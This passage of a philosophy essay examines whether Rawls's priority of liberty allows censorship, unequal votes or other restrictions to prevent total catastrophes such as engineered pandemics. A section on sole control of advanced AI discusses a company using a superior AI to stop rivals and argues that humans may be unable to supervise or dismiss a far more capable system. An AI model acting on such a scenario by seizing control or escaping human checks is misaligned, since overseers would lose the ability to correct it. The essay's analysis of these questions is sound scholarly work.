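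Rawls says that these conditions go together with the requirement of a constitutional crisis, but he describes a crisis in slightly different ways. In one passage, a crisis requires that democratic institutions cannot work effectively and their emergency procedures cannot operate. In others, it is enough that free institutions cannot take the steps they need to preserve themselves. The difference could matter a great deal if parliament is sitting and the courts are open, but only a ban on some political speech would save the country from destruction. This is not a crisis on the narrower description, since the institutions are working, but it arguably is on the wider one, because they cannot save themselves while leaving speech free.

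The text does not settle which description he meant, but the wider one fits his purpose better. He allows a government to suspend democracy to preserve democratic institutions, and it would be strange to forbid this in the one case where they will otherwise perish. The wider description also makes the doctrine less extreme than it first appears. Under it, the crisis requirement adds little to the condition that there be no alternative, and most of the dispute will be about whether the government has run out of other options.

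### How a society finds out whether a danger is real

Censorship can leave a ministry unaware that its safeguards have failed. It can also keep a society from discovering whether it is in danger at all, and this second effect is the best argument for the strict view. Suppose a health ministry announces that research at certain laboratories has a one in a hundred chance each year of starting a devastating pandemic. It closes the laboratories and bans criticism of the closure, because critics might encourage staff to carry on in secret. Virologists who think the ministry has misread the data can no longer say so, and neither can those who think the risk is ten times higher and the order covers too few laboratories. The ministry's estimate then goes unchallenged, so the ban that depends on it seems justified for as long as it lasts.

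This is also why the standard of evidence in section 34 and the protection of political speech support each other. Citizens cannot tell whether evidence would be acceptable to everyone if some of them are forbidden to dispute it. The argument assumes only that officials make mistakes, not that the truth always wins in open debate.

Rawls also argues that democracies are more stable than censors suppose. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Supreme Court had warned that a "revolutionary spark" might smoulder and then burst into a destructive fire. Rawls compares this to Hobbes's belief that political order is very fragile. He prefers Locke's view that people do not rebel unless they have suffered serious injustice for some time and see no other remedy. If speech is free, people voice their grievances before these become dangerous, and wise leaders treat talk of revolution as a warning that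 something needs to change.

Medina (2010), in *Militant Intolerant People*, doubts this. The leaders of revolutionary and terrorist movements are often not the people who have suffered most, and they may act on false beliefs. A revolution also needs many supporters, so the good sense of ordinary citizens gives some protection against it, but releasing a pathogen might take only a handful of people. Rawls's confidence in the stability of democracies is therefore much less reassuring about total catastrophe, although this does not affect the argument about discovering mistakes.

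Sunstein (2016) offers a different defence in *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, which asks why American law lets the government restrict political speech only when harm is imminent, yet judges most other regulation by costs and benefits. The costs and benefits of speech are hard to measure, but officials could still weigh them roughly. Officials may also be biased, though safeguards might reduce the bias. Sunstein thinks the best justification for the strict test is that the speech it protected has not turned out to be very harmful. He considers this probably true of the United States from 1960 to 2001 but less certain since, given recruitment to terrorism.

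This is a reasonable defence against ordinary dangers but a poor one against total catastrophe, because forty years without great harm are compatible with a small yearly chance of an event that nobody would survive. Rawls doesn't need it, since his case for political speech never depended on such speech doing little harm.

### Political speech and the other liberties

Rawls's reason for requiring a constitutional crisis before a government restricts political speech also applies to voting, political meetings and forming parties, but less directly to freedom of movement. During a quarantine, people can still write that it is pointless and vote against the ministers who ordered it, so they still have the means to correct a mistake. A quarantine that restricted a basic liberty would still have to satisfy the ordinary priority rule, but the government would not have to show that democratic institutions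 had stopped working.

The doctrine also gives little protection to the method for making a pathogen. Brandeis's remedy of more speech works when harm comes through persuasion, because others can answer a bad argument. Nobody can answer a set of working instructions, which are dangerous because they are correct. Rawls himself says that there should be no prior restraints on the press "except for special cases". (A prior restraint is an order that forbids publication in advance, as opposed to a penalty afterwards.)

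A federal court in Wisconsin faced such a case two years before Rawls gave his lecture. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and his editor wanted to show that official secrecy gave the public a false sense of security. The government asked for an injunction, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) granted one against publishing the technical portions.

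Warren, the judge, admitted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in its research. French physicists in the late 1930s, for instance, had overlooked a basic feature of chain reactions for about a year. Warren then compared the two possible mistakes. If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe press freedom. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he might open the way to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", after which the right to publish would be worthless. Nobody would be left to correct the second mistake if it led to annihilation, whereas people can repeal a bad law or overthrow a dictator.

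Warren's reasoning applies the argument from total catastrophe to a real magazine. It falls short of Rawls's standards because Warren found only that the article could speed up another country's weapons programme, not that annihilation was reasonably certain or imminent. He also acknowledged that intelligent and patriotic experts held opposite opinions. He compared the two mistakes in much the same way as Hand's formula, letting the gravity of the evil make up for doubts about its probability.

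His better argument is that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details, just as it can debate research laws without the steps for making a pathogen. But Morland was arguing that the secret was no longer secret, and publishing it was the most convincing proof of that.

According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, other newspapers then published the information, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979. The injunction could not keep the information secret, so it was hardly necessary for preventing its spread. No nuclear war followed, but this is weak evidence that the government was wrong, since most small risks do not come true even when the warnings are sound.

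The Federation of American Scientists had told Warren that similar cases could arise with other technologies. Its example was recombinant DNA, which might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, and also raise policy questions that badly need public discussion. It thought the two sides should settle such conflicts out of court.

### The objection that waiting is suicidal

Rawls partly anticipates the main objection to the strict view. He notes that Brandeis's insistence on imminence may appear irrational in many situations and "sometimes even suicidal". Jackson had made this point in *Dennis*, writing that if the government may act only against imminent danger, the law protects a plot throughout "its period of incubation", and by the time the government can act it is too late.

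Medina makes a similar complaint about the requirement of a constitutional crisis. In the Weimar Republic and the Second Spanish Republic, extremists of the left and right used their freedom to advocate subversion and compete for power, and so helped to destroy both democracies. Medina also finds it inconsistent of Rawls to let the law forbid incitement to imminent violence while saying that only a crisis justifies restricting political speech. The two positions are probably consistent, because the rule about incitement sets the limits of free political speech and the crisis requirement applies to restrictions on speech within those limits.

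The historical examples are harder to judge. Medina grants that Germany and Spain lacked a long constitutional tradition, and reports that Rawls blamed Weimar's fall on traditional elites who did not support it. Weimar also illustrates the danger of emergency restrictions. In February 1933, after a fire at the Reichstag, Hitler's government used an emergency decree to suspend freedom of speech, the press and assembly, citing a Communist threat. Medina prefers the American practice of balancing speech against other values, because American democracy has survived a civil war, two world wars and the attacks of 2001 under that practice. But the country's survival doesn't show that its restrictions on speech helped. The United States also imprisoned Debs under that practice, and Rawls thinks some of the restrictions did nothing to meet the emergency.

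The objection is stronger for sudden and irreversible harms than for revolutions. Police can wait until a mob reaches the courthouse and still stop it. With a self-spreading pathogen, the last chance to prevent the harm may be the day before someone posts the method. That could be years before anyone uses it, when no attack is imminent and parliament is working normally.

A defender of Rawls can answer some of this from the text. Section 34 requires harm to be reasonably certain *or* imminent, and the two final conditions in the lecture don't mention imminence. Imminence is probably best treated as a common sign that no alternative is left. If the last chance to act comes early, a government may be able to meet the conditions early too. This covers a harm that is distant but nearly certain, but not a one in a thousand chance of extinction, which is neither certain nor imminent and for which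 the comparison of risks is unavoidable.

The defender can also say that the strict doctrine rules out only one kind of measure. A government that may not silence critics of its biosecurity laws can still inspect laboratories, make it a crime to possess the pathogen and restrict the equipment for producing it, all years before any attack. The defender can therefore reject the charge that the doctrine is suicidal, because society can still protect itself while letting people criticize how it does so.

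That is a good answer as long as the danger comes from what people do in laboratories. It fails if the danger comes from politics, as when voters are about to elect a party that will abolish the inspections. Rawls would let them elect it. After an ordinary mistake, the losing side can point to the mistake and win the next election, but after this one there might be no next election. A constitution could reduce the danger by protecting the inspections in advance, much as a bill of rights protects free speech. If nobody did this in time, the strict doctrine requires accepting some risk of catastrophe to preserve self-government.

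Rawls did not think waiting was always right. In *A Theory of Justice*, he expects an intolerant sect to grow more tolerant as its members come to value the liberties they enjoy. But he adds that a sect might be so strong from the start, or grow so fast, that its members have no time to change. He calls this a practical dilemma that philosophy alone cannot resolve.

### The supreme emergency exemption

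In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls allows an exception to another strict rule, the ban on directly attacking civilians, in what Michael Walzer calls a supreme emergency. Britain was arguably justified in bombing German cities after France fell in June 1940, when it was alone and had no other way to break Germany's superior power. Rawls thinks this period lasted at least until late 1941, and perhaps until the German surrender at Stalingrad in February 1943. He thinks the bombing of Dresden in 1945 came far too late to qualify. He also condemns the attacks on Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because the United States was never in a supreme emergency in its war with Japan.

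Rawls bases the exception on more than Britain's survival. He argues that a Nazi victory threatened immeasurable evil for civilized life everywhere and that the future of constitutional democracy was at stake. Medina (2024), in *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach*, contrasts Rawls's exception with Walzer's, which any political community could invoke to save itself, whatever its moral qualities.

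A total catastrophe would be at least as bad as a Nazi victory, and silencing a speaker is much less terrible than burning a city. If Rawls allows a government to kill innocent people to prevent a Nazi victory, it is hard to see how he could forbid it to censor a speech to prevent a total catastrophe. This is a strong argument that he did not believe in obeying strict rules regardless of the consequences.

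Rawls's acceptance of a supreme emergency exemption in war doesn't show that the exemption belongs in his theory of domestic justice. Medina argues that it is inconsistent with that theory because it treats innocent civilians merely as means, and that the extremity of the situation doesn't remove the inconsistency. If so, extending the exemption to the basic liberties would extend the inconsistency too. The priority of liberty also has its own exception, for constitutional crises, which Rawls designed for citizens who share free institutions, as countries at war do not. A government that could show such a crisis could restrict liberty while following the priority rule, but if it appealed to supreme emergency instead, it would be admitting that it was breaking that rule.

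The exemption would permit very little in any case. Rawls says Britain had to be sure the bombing would do substantial good, and that a "doubtful marginal gain" could not justify it. Some prohibitions, such as the one on torturing prisoners of war, still applied. Britain was also already fighting the enemy it feared. A ban that might slightly reduce the chance of a future pandemic would not come close to meeting these conditions.

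Britain's domestic politics in those years is a more useful precedent for the parliament that wants to postpone an election. The country was due to hold a general election by the end of 1940 but did not hold one until 1945. Parliament was plainly still working, since a debate in the House of Commons had brought down the prime minister in May 1940. Yet few people think the postponement was a serious injustice, which is awkward for the strict view. Parliament extended its own term by only a year at a time, and the main parties were governing together, so no party was using the delay to keep its chief rival out of office. Neither condition would hold if a parliament postponed an election for ten years because the opposition might win.

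## Whether some may be given less liberty than others to prevent catastrophe

When Britain postponed its general election during the Second World War, all voters equally lost their vote for five years. A government that feared a catastrophe could instead hold elections on time but let only some people vote, such as those who had passed an examination on pandemics and AI. This would take the vote from fewer people than a postponement, but Rawls would find it harder to justify because the loss would be unequal. The other half of his priority rule sets a different test for unequal liberty.

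### What people with less liberty must get in return

To judge an equal restriction, Rawls asks what a representative equal citizen would prefer. When a restriction is unequal, no single citizen can represent all the others, so he takes the standpoint of those who would have less liberty. They must be able to accept the restriction because it makes their other liberties more secure. Benefits to everyone else don't count, and neither does money. A government defending the examination would have to convince a taxi driver who failed it that losing the vote better protected the driver's own freedom of conscience and safety from assault.

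Rawls's main illustration is John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century proposal to give everyone a vote and educated people extra votes. Mill wanted the educated to have enough votes to stop the uneducated from passing laws in their own class interest, but too few to pass such laws themselves. He thought everyone would gain, including people with a single vote. Rawls points out that the proposal satisfies the priority of liberty only if people with a single vote gain, first of all, greater security for their other liberties. Mill never quite said that they would, though Rawls thinks his reasoning suggests it.

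Rawls compares the state to a ship to show why someone might accept fewer votes than others. Passengers let the captain steer because the captain knows more than they do and wants to arrive safely just as much. Rawls says plural voting may be perfectly just to the extent that politics is like this.

The comparison to a ship's captain suits preventing extinction better than it suits most politics, because the captain would drown with the passengers. An educated minority may gain from a tax that hurts everyone else, but not from a pathogen that kills everybody. People's interests still differ over how much risk to take. Those who own shares in an AI company, or who hope AI will cure their disease, may accept a risk that others would refuse.

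The captain's skill is a bigger problem. We can judge captains by the ships they have brought into port, but nobody has a record of preventing extinctions that we could compare with anyone else's. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that experts on the very long term may not be much better than lay people, which would be a reason to rely on a large and varied group.

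Knowledgeable voters may also have other traits that distort their judgment. An examination on AI would probably favour people whose salaries depend on AI. In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* (2025), Gibbons replies that such reasoning also counts against democracy. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks ordinary voters are unbiased, but it doesn't help Mill's case, which requires the favoured voters to be noticeably better than the rest.

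The treaty between city-states to enslave prisoners of war rather than kill them, as they had before, is a harsher example. It is also closer to catastrophe, because the captives give up their liberty and keep their lives. Rawls's test refers only to other liberties, so the example suggests that survival can also be part of what people get in return for giving up a liberty. The treaty is defensible partly because the free citizens of roughly equal cities agree to it while any of them might still be captured. A conqueror who offered defeated people a choice between slavery and death would get their agreement too, but that agreement would not justify enslaving them.

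Rawls also expects the cities to abandon slavery in time, since exchanging prisoners would be better. Anyone who defends unequal liberty as necessary for survival must therefore show that the alternative really is death and that there is no better option, as exchanging prisoners is for the cities.

### Porter and Gibbons's argument against requiring equal votes

Porter and Gibbons ask more generally whether the parties in the original position should require equal political liberty at all. They argue that the danger of existential catastrophe gives the parties a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice, where "democracy" means any system with equal and universal suffrage.

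The parties don't know which generation they belong to, and Rawls has them choose principles they would want all earlier generations to have followed. No generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that made its own destruction more likely. Porter and Gibbons also rely on Rawls's remark that a principle of basic needs might come before the first principle. They add that even parties who cared only about their own generation would worry if the risk over the next century were within a factor of ten of Ord's 1 in 6.

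The parties also know general facts about politics, some of them discouraging. Becoming informed takes a lot of effort and brings an individual voter almost no benefit, so most voters remain ignorant of even basic facts about their government. They have just as little incentive to correct their biases, and in a partisan group they may lose friends by doing so. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer policies with visible benefits now to policies that will help people who cannot yet vote. Most existential risks are technical, individually unlikely and far off, so they are especially hard for such voters and politicians to deal with.

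Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always minimizes existential risk, but they don't claim that another system would do better. They say nobody knows which system would minimize it. They compare the parties to a man who must bet on several kinds of horse race before he has time to inspect the horses. He sees one colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in worse condition, but he has some reason to doubt that this colt will win every race.

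They would therefore remove equal political liberty from Rawls's principles and keep everything else, including liberty of conscience and fair equality of opportunity. Societies could then try liberal systems that are not democratic, such as giving more power to knowledgeable voters (an "epistocracy") or choosing legislators by lot (a "lottocracy"). Porter and Gibbons call this approach political experimentalism. They stress that existential risk gives the parties a significant but not necessarily decisive reason to adopt it.

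That qualification matters because Rawls's test requires the liberties of people with less political power to be more secure, and Porter and Gibbons show only that they might be. In support, they quote Rawls's remark that the political liberties are "subordinate to the other freedoms". But Rawls says this holds only to the extent that the state resembles a ship with a skilled captain who shares the passengers' interests, and that resemblance is the point in dispute.

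Porter and Gibbons also hold democracy to a very high standard, since it is doubtful whether any institution always minimizes existential risk. People sometimes use free speech to spread dangerous methods, and liberty of conscience protects sects that look forward to the end of the world. The same argument would give the parties some reason to drop these liberties too, and Porter and Gibbons accept that similar arguments might lead to further revisions. A Rawlsian could take this as a sign that the standard is wrong. A fully adequate scheme must protect people adequately against catastrophe, but it need not reduce the risk to the lowest possible level.

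### Their replies to objections

One objection is that the danger of extinction never goes away, so conditions are never favorable enough for Rawls's principles to apply. In that case, the danger could not be an argument against just one part of those principles. Porter and Gibbons answer that Rawls thought conditions in the United States were favorable in his own time, even though a nuclear war could have destroyed the country. This seems right, but it also means that the existence of such a risk does not by itself suspend the priority of liberty.

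Rawls also says that the parties must consider the "strains of commitment". They must not agree to principles that people could not honour if they ended up in the worst position. Losing political equality might seem to put people in such a position. Porter and Gibbons reply that a position is unacceptable only if it fails to guarantee people's interest in developing their moral powers, and that their proposal is meant to protect that interest. This is a good reply if the new system reduces the risk. If it increased the risk, the people who had lost their votes would be less safe than before and could not vote to end the system.

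A more practical objection is that a constitution could deal with catastrophe without giving anyone fewer votes. It might, for example, set up an independent biosecurity agency that a bare majority could not easily overrule. Porter and Gibbons doubt that this would be enough, because existing democracies have very different constitutions and most do next to nothing about existential risk. They also consider reforms such as ombudsmen for future generations, quotas for young legislators and randomly chosen assemblies. They argue that these might make a government care more about the future, but that it could still be badly wrong about it.

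However, the present neglect may show only that few democracies have tried limiting everyone's political liberty equally, for example by creating an agency that the majority cannot easily overrule. Rawls finds equal limits easier to justify than unequal ones. People who want unequal votes should therefore have to show that equal limits would fail, and the poor record of governments that never adopted such limits doesn't show that.

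Other defenders of democracy deny that ignorant voters must make ignorant decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong just as often. Porter and Gibbons doubt that most voters are more likely to be right than wrong about existential risk, and they add that the ballot usually includes no policy to address it.

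They respond similarly to the claim that large, diverse groups can outperform small groups of experts, which they think is true only if the members are competent enough. Voters could also take their views from well-informed parties or newspapers, but people who don't have time to judge a policy may not have time to find out which newspaper to trust.

### Self-respect and the record of other systems

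Porter and Gibbons mostly set aside what they regard as Rawls's most important argument for equal political liberty, which concerns self-respect. Rawls thinks self-respect is perhaps the main good a society can help its members have. In a just society, it depends much more on everyone having the same status as a citizen than on income. People who accepted less than equal liberty would weaken their political position and let society publicly declare them inferior, which he calls "humiliating and destructive of self-esteem".

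Porter and Gibbons deny that unequal political liberty implies unequal moral status. Judicial review gives judges a power that other citizens lack, and nobody concludes that other citizens are inferior. But an examination for voters would sort the whole population into those fit to judge and those unfit, which judicial review doesn't do, and anyone who failed would be reminded of the result at every election.

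Choosing legislators by lot, or lottocracy, would insult nobody, since everyone would have the same chance of selection. The argument from self-respect is therefore a strong objection to epistocracy but hardly an objection to lottocracy. Špecián, in *Democracy and Anthropic Risk*, counts selection by lot as a reform within democracy, so one of Porter and Gibbons's main alternatives may not be a case of unequal liberty.

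If equal votes were certain to lead to extinction, the humiliation of losing them would be minor compared with survival. Schmidt and Barrett report John Halstead's argument that nearly every major theory of democracy allows the best procedure for avoiding disaster to take precedence when the stakes are very high. But people who failed the examination would certainly lose their equal status, while the extra safety is so far a conjecture.

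The record of actual governments gives the conjecture little support. Schmidt and Barrett note that authoritarian states have done badly on environmental problems, as defenders of authoritarian climate policy often acknowledge. They know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy.

Porter and Gibbons don't deny that today's democracies outperform today's authoritarian regimes. They suggest that liberal institutions may explain this better than elections do, and that a liberal state without equal votes might perform better still. It might, but democracy, despite its handicaps, has outperformed every alternative tried so far, and Špecián observes that its critics struggle to name an attractive alternative that isn't hypothetical.

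Porter and Gibbons want to find out by experiment which system would best handle an existential catastrophe. They accept that nobody can wait for one to happen, so we would have to judge each system indirectly, by whether its decisions seemed informed and far-sighted. Experiments can go wrong, and somebody has to be able to stop them. Špecián would test new methods of collective decision-making on a digital platform, where people could survive the failures and leave easily. In a real society, people who had lost their votes would have to rely on those who still had them to admit that the experiment had failed.

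### Sole control of advanced AI

Suppose a company builds an AI system far more capable than any other and uses it to stop anyone else from building one. The company promises to prevent engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and to leave everyone's speech, worship and private life alone. In return, the company alone will decide what the system does, and no court or legislature will be able to overrule its decisions. A government might make the same offer and then stop holding elections.

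Sole control of a dangerous technology makes liberty unequal when nobody can remove or overrule the people in control. Others may still vote, but their votes no longer decide the most important questions. A democratic government can own every nuclear weapon in the country without reducing anybody's political liberty, because voters can replace the people in charge. The same is true of a company that owns a powerful machine, if the legislature can regulate it. Rawls noticed that political power accumulates quickly even without such a machine, and that those who gain an advantage can often use the state's coercive apparatus to keep it.

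The company could find some support in Rawls. He reports the classical liberal view that people forced to choose between political liberty and all their other liberties should prefer a good sovereign who respected those other liberties and upheld the rule of law. The treaty about captives suggests that people might reasonably accept an even worse position if the only alternative were death.

Their other liberties might not be more secure. Republicanism, a tradition in political theory unconnected with the American party, defines freedom as the absence of domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) adopts the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. Pettit's example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave can do many things, but only while the master stays kind,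 and will probably take care to keep the master happy. Similarly, newspapers under the company's rule might be allowed to print anything and still avoid criticizing the company.

A Rawlsian can see the problem without accepting the whole republican theory. If the company can ignore its duty not to interfere and no court can stop it, people speak and worship by its permission and no longer have those liberties in Rawls's sense. Unlike the classical liberals' good sovereign, who at least upheld the rule of law, the company is above the law.

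Rawls treats control over the powerful as part of what makes the other liberties safe. He says constitutional limits on majorities should go no further than the point where the danger from losing such control balances the security gained. If one party had sole control, everyone else would completely lose their control over the powerful.

This doesn't settle the matter if catastrophe is otherwise almost certain, because living by someone's permission is better than dying. But the treaty about captives justifies such an arrangement only as a step towards something better. The company would have to show, for example, that several governments could not share control of the system or that a court could not supervise it. Unlike the citizens of the city-states, the company's owners already know which side of the arrangement they will be on. They may even have helped create the danger from which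 they offer protection.

Perhaps the AI system could follow fixed rules, so that no human being would dominate anyone. Hamilton discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that algorithmic government could reduce domination, because algorithms have no wills of their own and leave less to officials' discretion. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, citizens need equal influence over its officials, since otherwise the algorithm may carry out its creators' will. A company that answers to nobody doesn't give citizens that influence. A system capable of preventing every catastrophe might also have something closer to a will than a loan-scoring program does.

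Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a milder arrangement in which a superintelligent AI has authority over a limited field, people can override it, and they must periodically renew its mandate. Rost doubts that they could supervise it properly even then, and contrasts it with a central bank. Legislators may not follow all of a bank's reasoning, but they can see whether it has met its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it, but each works only if legislators can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If an AI were far more capable than its supervisors, all the checks would weaken together, and the right to dismiss it would be of little use because the supervisors couldn't tell when to do so.

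Rost accepts that several AI systems with different objectives might check one another. If one company had sole control, this remedy would be lost, because legislators would have no comparable system with which to examine the company's claims.

### Who could judge that the others would accept

Under Rawls's test, we ask whether people with less liberty could accept the arrangement from the standpoint of a constitutional convention. The test is easy to abuse because it doesn't require an actual vote, so anyone who wants sole control can claim that everybody would agree if they understood the danger. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the similar mistake of thinking that knowing better than other people what should be done gives someone the right to rule them. Schmidt and Barrett add that few theorists think a state can make itself legitimate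 by doing enough good.

Rawls argues that later agreement is not enough, which would count against the company if it proposed to ask people only once they had seen the benefits. He imagines a psychological process that would convert each of two people to the other's religion, and argues that imposing it on them would be wrong even if both sincerely held their new beliefs afterward. He is discussing paternalism, but the example fits this case closely, since a company with a very capable AI might be able to persuade people to approve of whatever it had done.

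Even without manipulation, people would have little evidence to base their approval on. Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, points out that earlier theories of emergency government depend on people approving of the measures afterwards, having experienced the danger themselves. If a government prevents a forecast disaster, people never experience it. After twenty quiet years, the company could claim to have averted a dozen catastrophes, its critics could claim that there had never been any danger, and the public would be unable to tell who was right.

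It would be safer to let the people with less liberty judge the arrangement for themselves at regular intervals and end it if they chose. Rost describes how ancient Rome did something similar with its dictators. In an extreme emergency the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority, but for six months at most, and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, the most famous of them, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost thinks the system worked because a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited and he would have faced consequences for refusing to step down. Neither would be true of a company whose AI could outwit or overpower everyone else.

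In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari count regular renewal and the power to reverse decisions among democracy's defining features. They argue that institutions designed to protect people in the distant future would have to be permanent and beyond the reach of voters, and so would replace democracy rather than reform it. They leave open whether survival might justify giving up democracy, but object to people who deny that it would be lost.

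If people had the power to end the arrangement, badly informed voters might use it just when the protection mattered most. A constitution could reduce this danger by requiring a delay or more than a bare majority, but the required majority could not be set too high. Gregory and Maheshwari think a 90 per cent requirement would make an arrangement effectively permanent. If the company accepted a power that people could really use, it would no longer have the kind of control that puts their other liberties in danger. Refusing because they might use it would concede that they might not accept the arrangement.

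## How to weigh a certain loss of liberty against a risk of losing all of it

A citizen who accepts a restriction to prevent a total catastrophe gives up some liberty for certain and gets only a lower risk in return. The catastrophe might never have happened, or it might happen anyway. We have to decide how much liberty a given reduction in risk is worth, whether we defend the restriction as a protection of liberty, of bodily integrity or of security. That seems to require measuring liberty, which H. L. A. Hart doubted anyone could do.

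### Whether liberties can be added up

Hart raised the objection in *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority* (1973), a critical review of *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls had told lawmakers to seek the most extensive system of liberties, and Hart replied that this settles only the simplest cases. If a town lifts a ban on public meetings on Sundays, its freedom of assembly becomes more extensive, because people can do everything they could before and also meet on Sundays. But if a country starts to let newspapers print confessions before a trial, the press gains some freedom and defendants lose some protection. To say whether the whole system has become more extensive, we would need to know how much press freedom makes up for the lost protection, and because liberties have no common unit, anyone who answers is judging which liberty matters more.

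This objection doesn't seem to apply to a total catastrophe. A society with no liberties has a less extensive system of liberty than any other, and we don't need a unit of measurement to see that. If everyone would certainly die unless the government banned an article, the choice would be as easy as the one about Sundays.

The difficulty returns when the catastrophe is possible but not certain. We can still rank full liberty above slightly restricted liberty, and slightly restricted liberty above none. But we can't tell from the ranking whether slightly restricted liberty for certain is better than a nine in ten chance of full liberty and a one in ten chance of none, because that depends on how much liberty the restriction takes away.

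Rawls largely accepted Hart's criticism. In the lecture, he calls the criterion of greatest extent "purely quantitative" and admits that he hadn't followed it consistently. He also describes a case in which adding liberties would leave people with less liberty. We might each like a right to use public places and resources whenever we want to spread our political views, but if everyone had this right, we would get in one another's way so badly that there would be less effective political speech than before. He therefore began to judge a scheme of liberties by whether it is adequate for the two moral powers, rather than by how extensive it is.

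This may help a judge choosing between a newspaper and a defendant, but it doesn't deal with risk. The test of adequacy compares schemes by what they provide while they exist, so it gives no way to judge a scheme that provides everything today but has a one in ten chance of disappearing. Rawls would presumably care about this, since he mentions the conditions liberties need for their "enduring exercise" and wants citizens to be able to pursue their good "over a complete life". A scheme that was almost certain to collapse next year would not be adequate by that standard, but he never says how likely a scheme must be to survive.

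### A worked example

Suppose, despite Hart, that we could score liberty from 0, meaning none, to 1, meaning all the basic liberties in full. We could then compare a society with and without a restriction, using four quantities:

- p0 is the chance of total catastrophe without the restriction.
- p1 is the chance of total catastrophe with it.
- q is the chance that the restriction itself hardens into permanent tyranny.
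- c is the share of liberty that the restriction costs if neither disaster happens.

Without the restriction, the expected amount of liberty is 1 − p0. With it, society avoids both disasters with probability 1 − p1 − q and then has 1 − c of its liberty left. The restriction therefore increases expected liberty when

(1 − p1 − q)(1 − c) > 1 − p0.

The figures in this example are invented and do not estimate any real danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent without the restriction (p0) and 4 per cent with it (p1). The restriction removes 2 per cent of liberty (c) and has a 1 per cent chance of itself leading to the loss of all liberty (q). Expected liberty is then (1 − 0.04 − 0.01) × 0.98, or 0.931, with the restriction and 0.900 without it, so the restriction preserves more liberty. If q is 5 per cent instead, expected liberty with the restriction falls to 0.892, which is less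 than without it. The two options are equal when q is about 4.2 per cent.

Rearranging the inequality makes it easier to see why:

p0 − p1 > q + c(1 − p1 − q).

The restriction has to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than the risk of tyranny plus the liberty lost to the restriction itself, which counts only if society stays free. In the example, the reduction of 6 percentage points has to exceed a total of about 2.9, made up of 1 point for tyranny and about 1.9 for the restriction.

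The formula favours drastic measures less than we might expect. Losing all liberty counts as a loss of 1, so it is only fifty times as bad as losing 2 per cent. If the danger is one in a thousand, a restriction that takes away 2 per cent of liberty leaves less expected liberty (0.980) than no restriction (0.999), even if it eliminates the danger and could never lead to tyranny.

However, the share of liberty lost to a temporary restriction depends on the period we consider. If a ban takes away a fifth of everyone's liberty for ten years, they lose 20 per cent of it over a decade, 2 per cent over a century and 0.2 per cent over a thousand years. If a permanent catastrophe happens at the start, they lose all of it over any period. By looking far enough ahead, a government could make almost any temporary restriction seem negligible. Counting only the liberty of people now alive avoids this,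 because it limits the period to several decades.

### What the formula assumes and what Rawls would reject

The formula assumes that "2 per cent of liberty" means something, which Hart denied. It also gives extinction and permanent tyranny the same score of zero. That may be right about liberty, but most people would still care which happened. A total catastrophe can itself take the form of subjugation, so to avoid counting the same disaster twice, p0 and p1 must cover the dangers that the government is trying to prevent, and q only the tyranny that the restriction would cause.

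Averaging also leaves out caution. Suppose a restriction would take 15 per cent of everyone's liberty and eliminate a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Average liberty would be 0.85 with the restriction and 0.90 without it, but a cautious citizen might still want the restriction. Standard decision theory can allow for this, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, an outcome that is twice as worth choosing need not have twice the utility. If we take the square root of each amount of liberty before averaging, the restriction comes out ahead, by 0.92 to 0.90, but the idea of liberty doesn't determine whether we should take the square root.

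In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls supports his two principles partly with the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. The rule doesn't help here because, unless the restriction removes every chance of disaster, the worst outcome is a total loss of liberty whether or not the government adopts the restriction.

Rawls would object most to adding the liberties together, because he gives priority to particular liberties, not to their total. The formula treats a slight limit on what everyone may publish about pathogens the same as the complete suppression of a small religion if each reduces the total by 2 per cent. It also resembles Hand's formula for restricting speech, which Rawls rejected. But he can't object to every use of probabilities, because he weighed uncertain losses of liberty against each other when he justified an agency with the power to punish.

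To follow his later view more closely, we would drop c and ask whether the restricted scheme is still fully adequate. If it is, we compare the chances of keeping an adequate scheme, which are 95 per cent with the restriction and 90 per cent without. If the restriction suppresses the small religion, the scheme isn't adequate, so we don't compare the chances.

This is probably the best a Rawlsian can do with numbers, although Rawls never proposed it and it does maximize something, the chance of keeping an adequate scheme. It also gives no weight to losses of liberty that leave the scheme adequate, so it would allow a government to limit publishing slightly even if this reduced the danger by only one in a billion.

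### Strict priority when nothing is certain

This problem is worse when the cost is wealth, or a freedom that isn't on Rawls's list, such as running a business. Strict priority is clear enough when we know what each policy will do, but Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that all theories that use it go wrong when the outcomes are uncertain.

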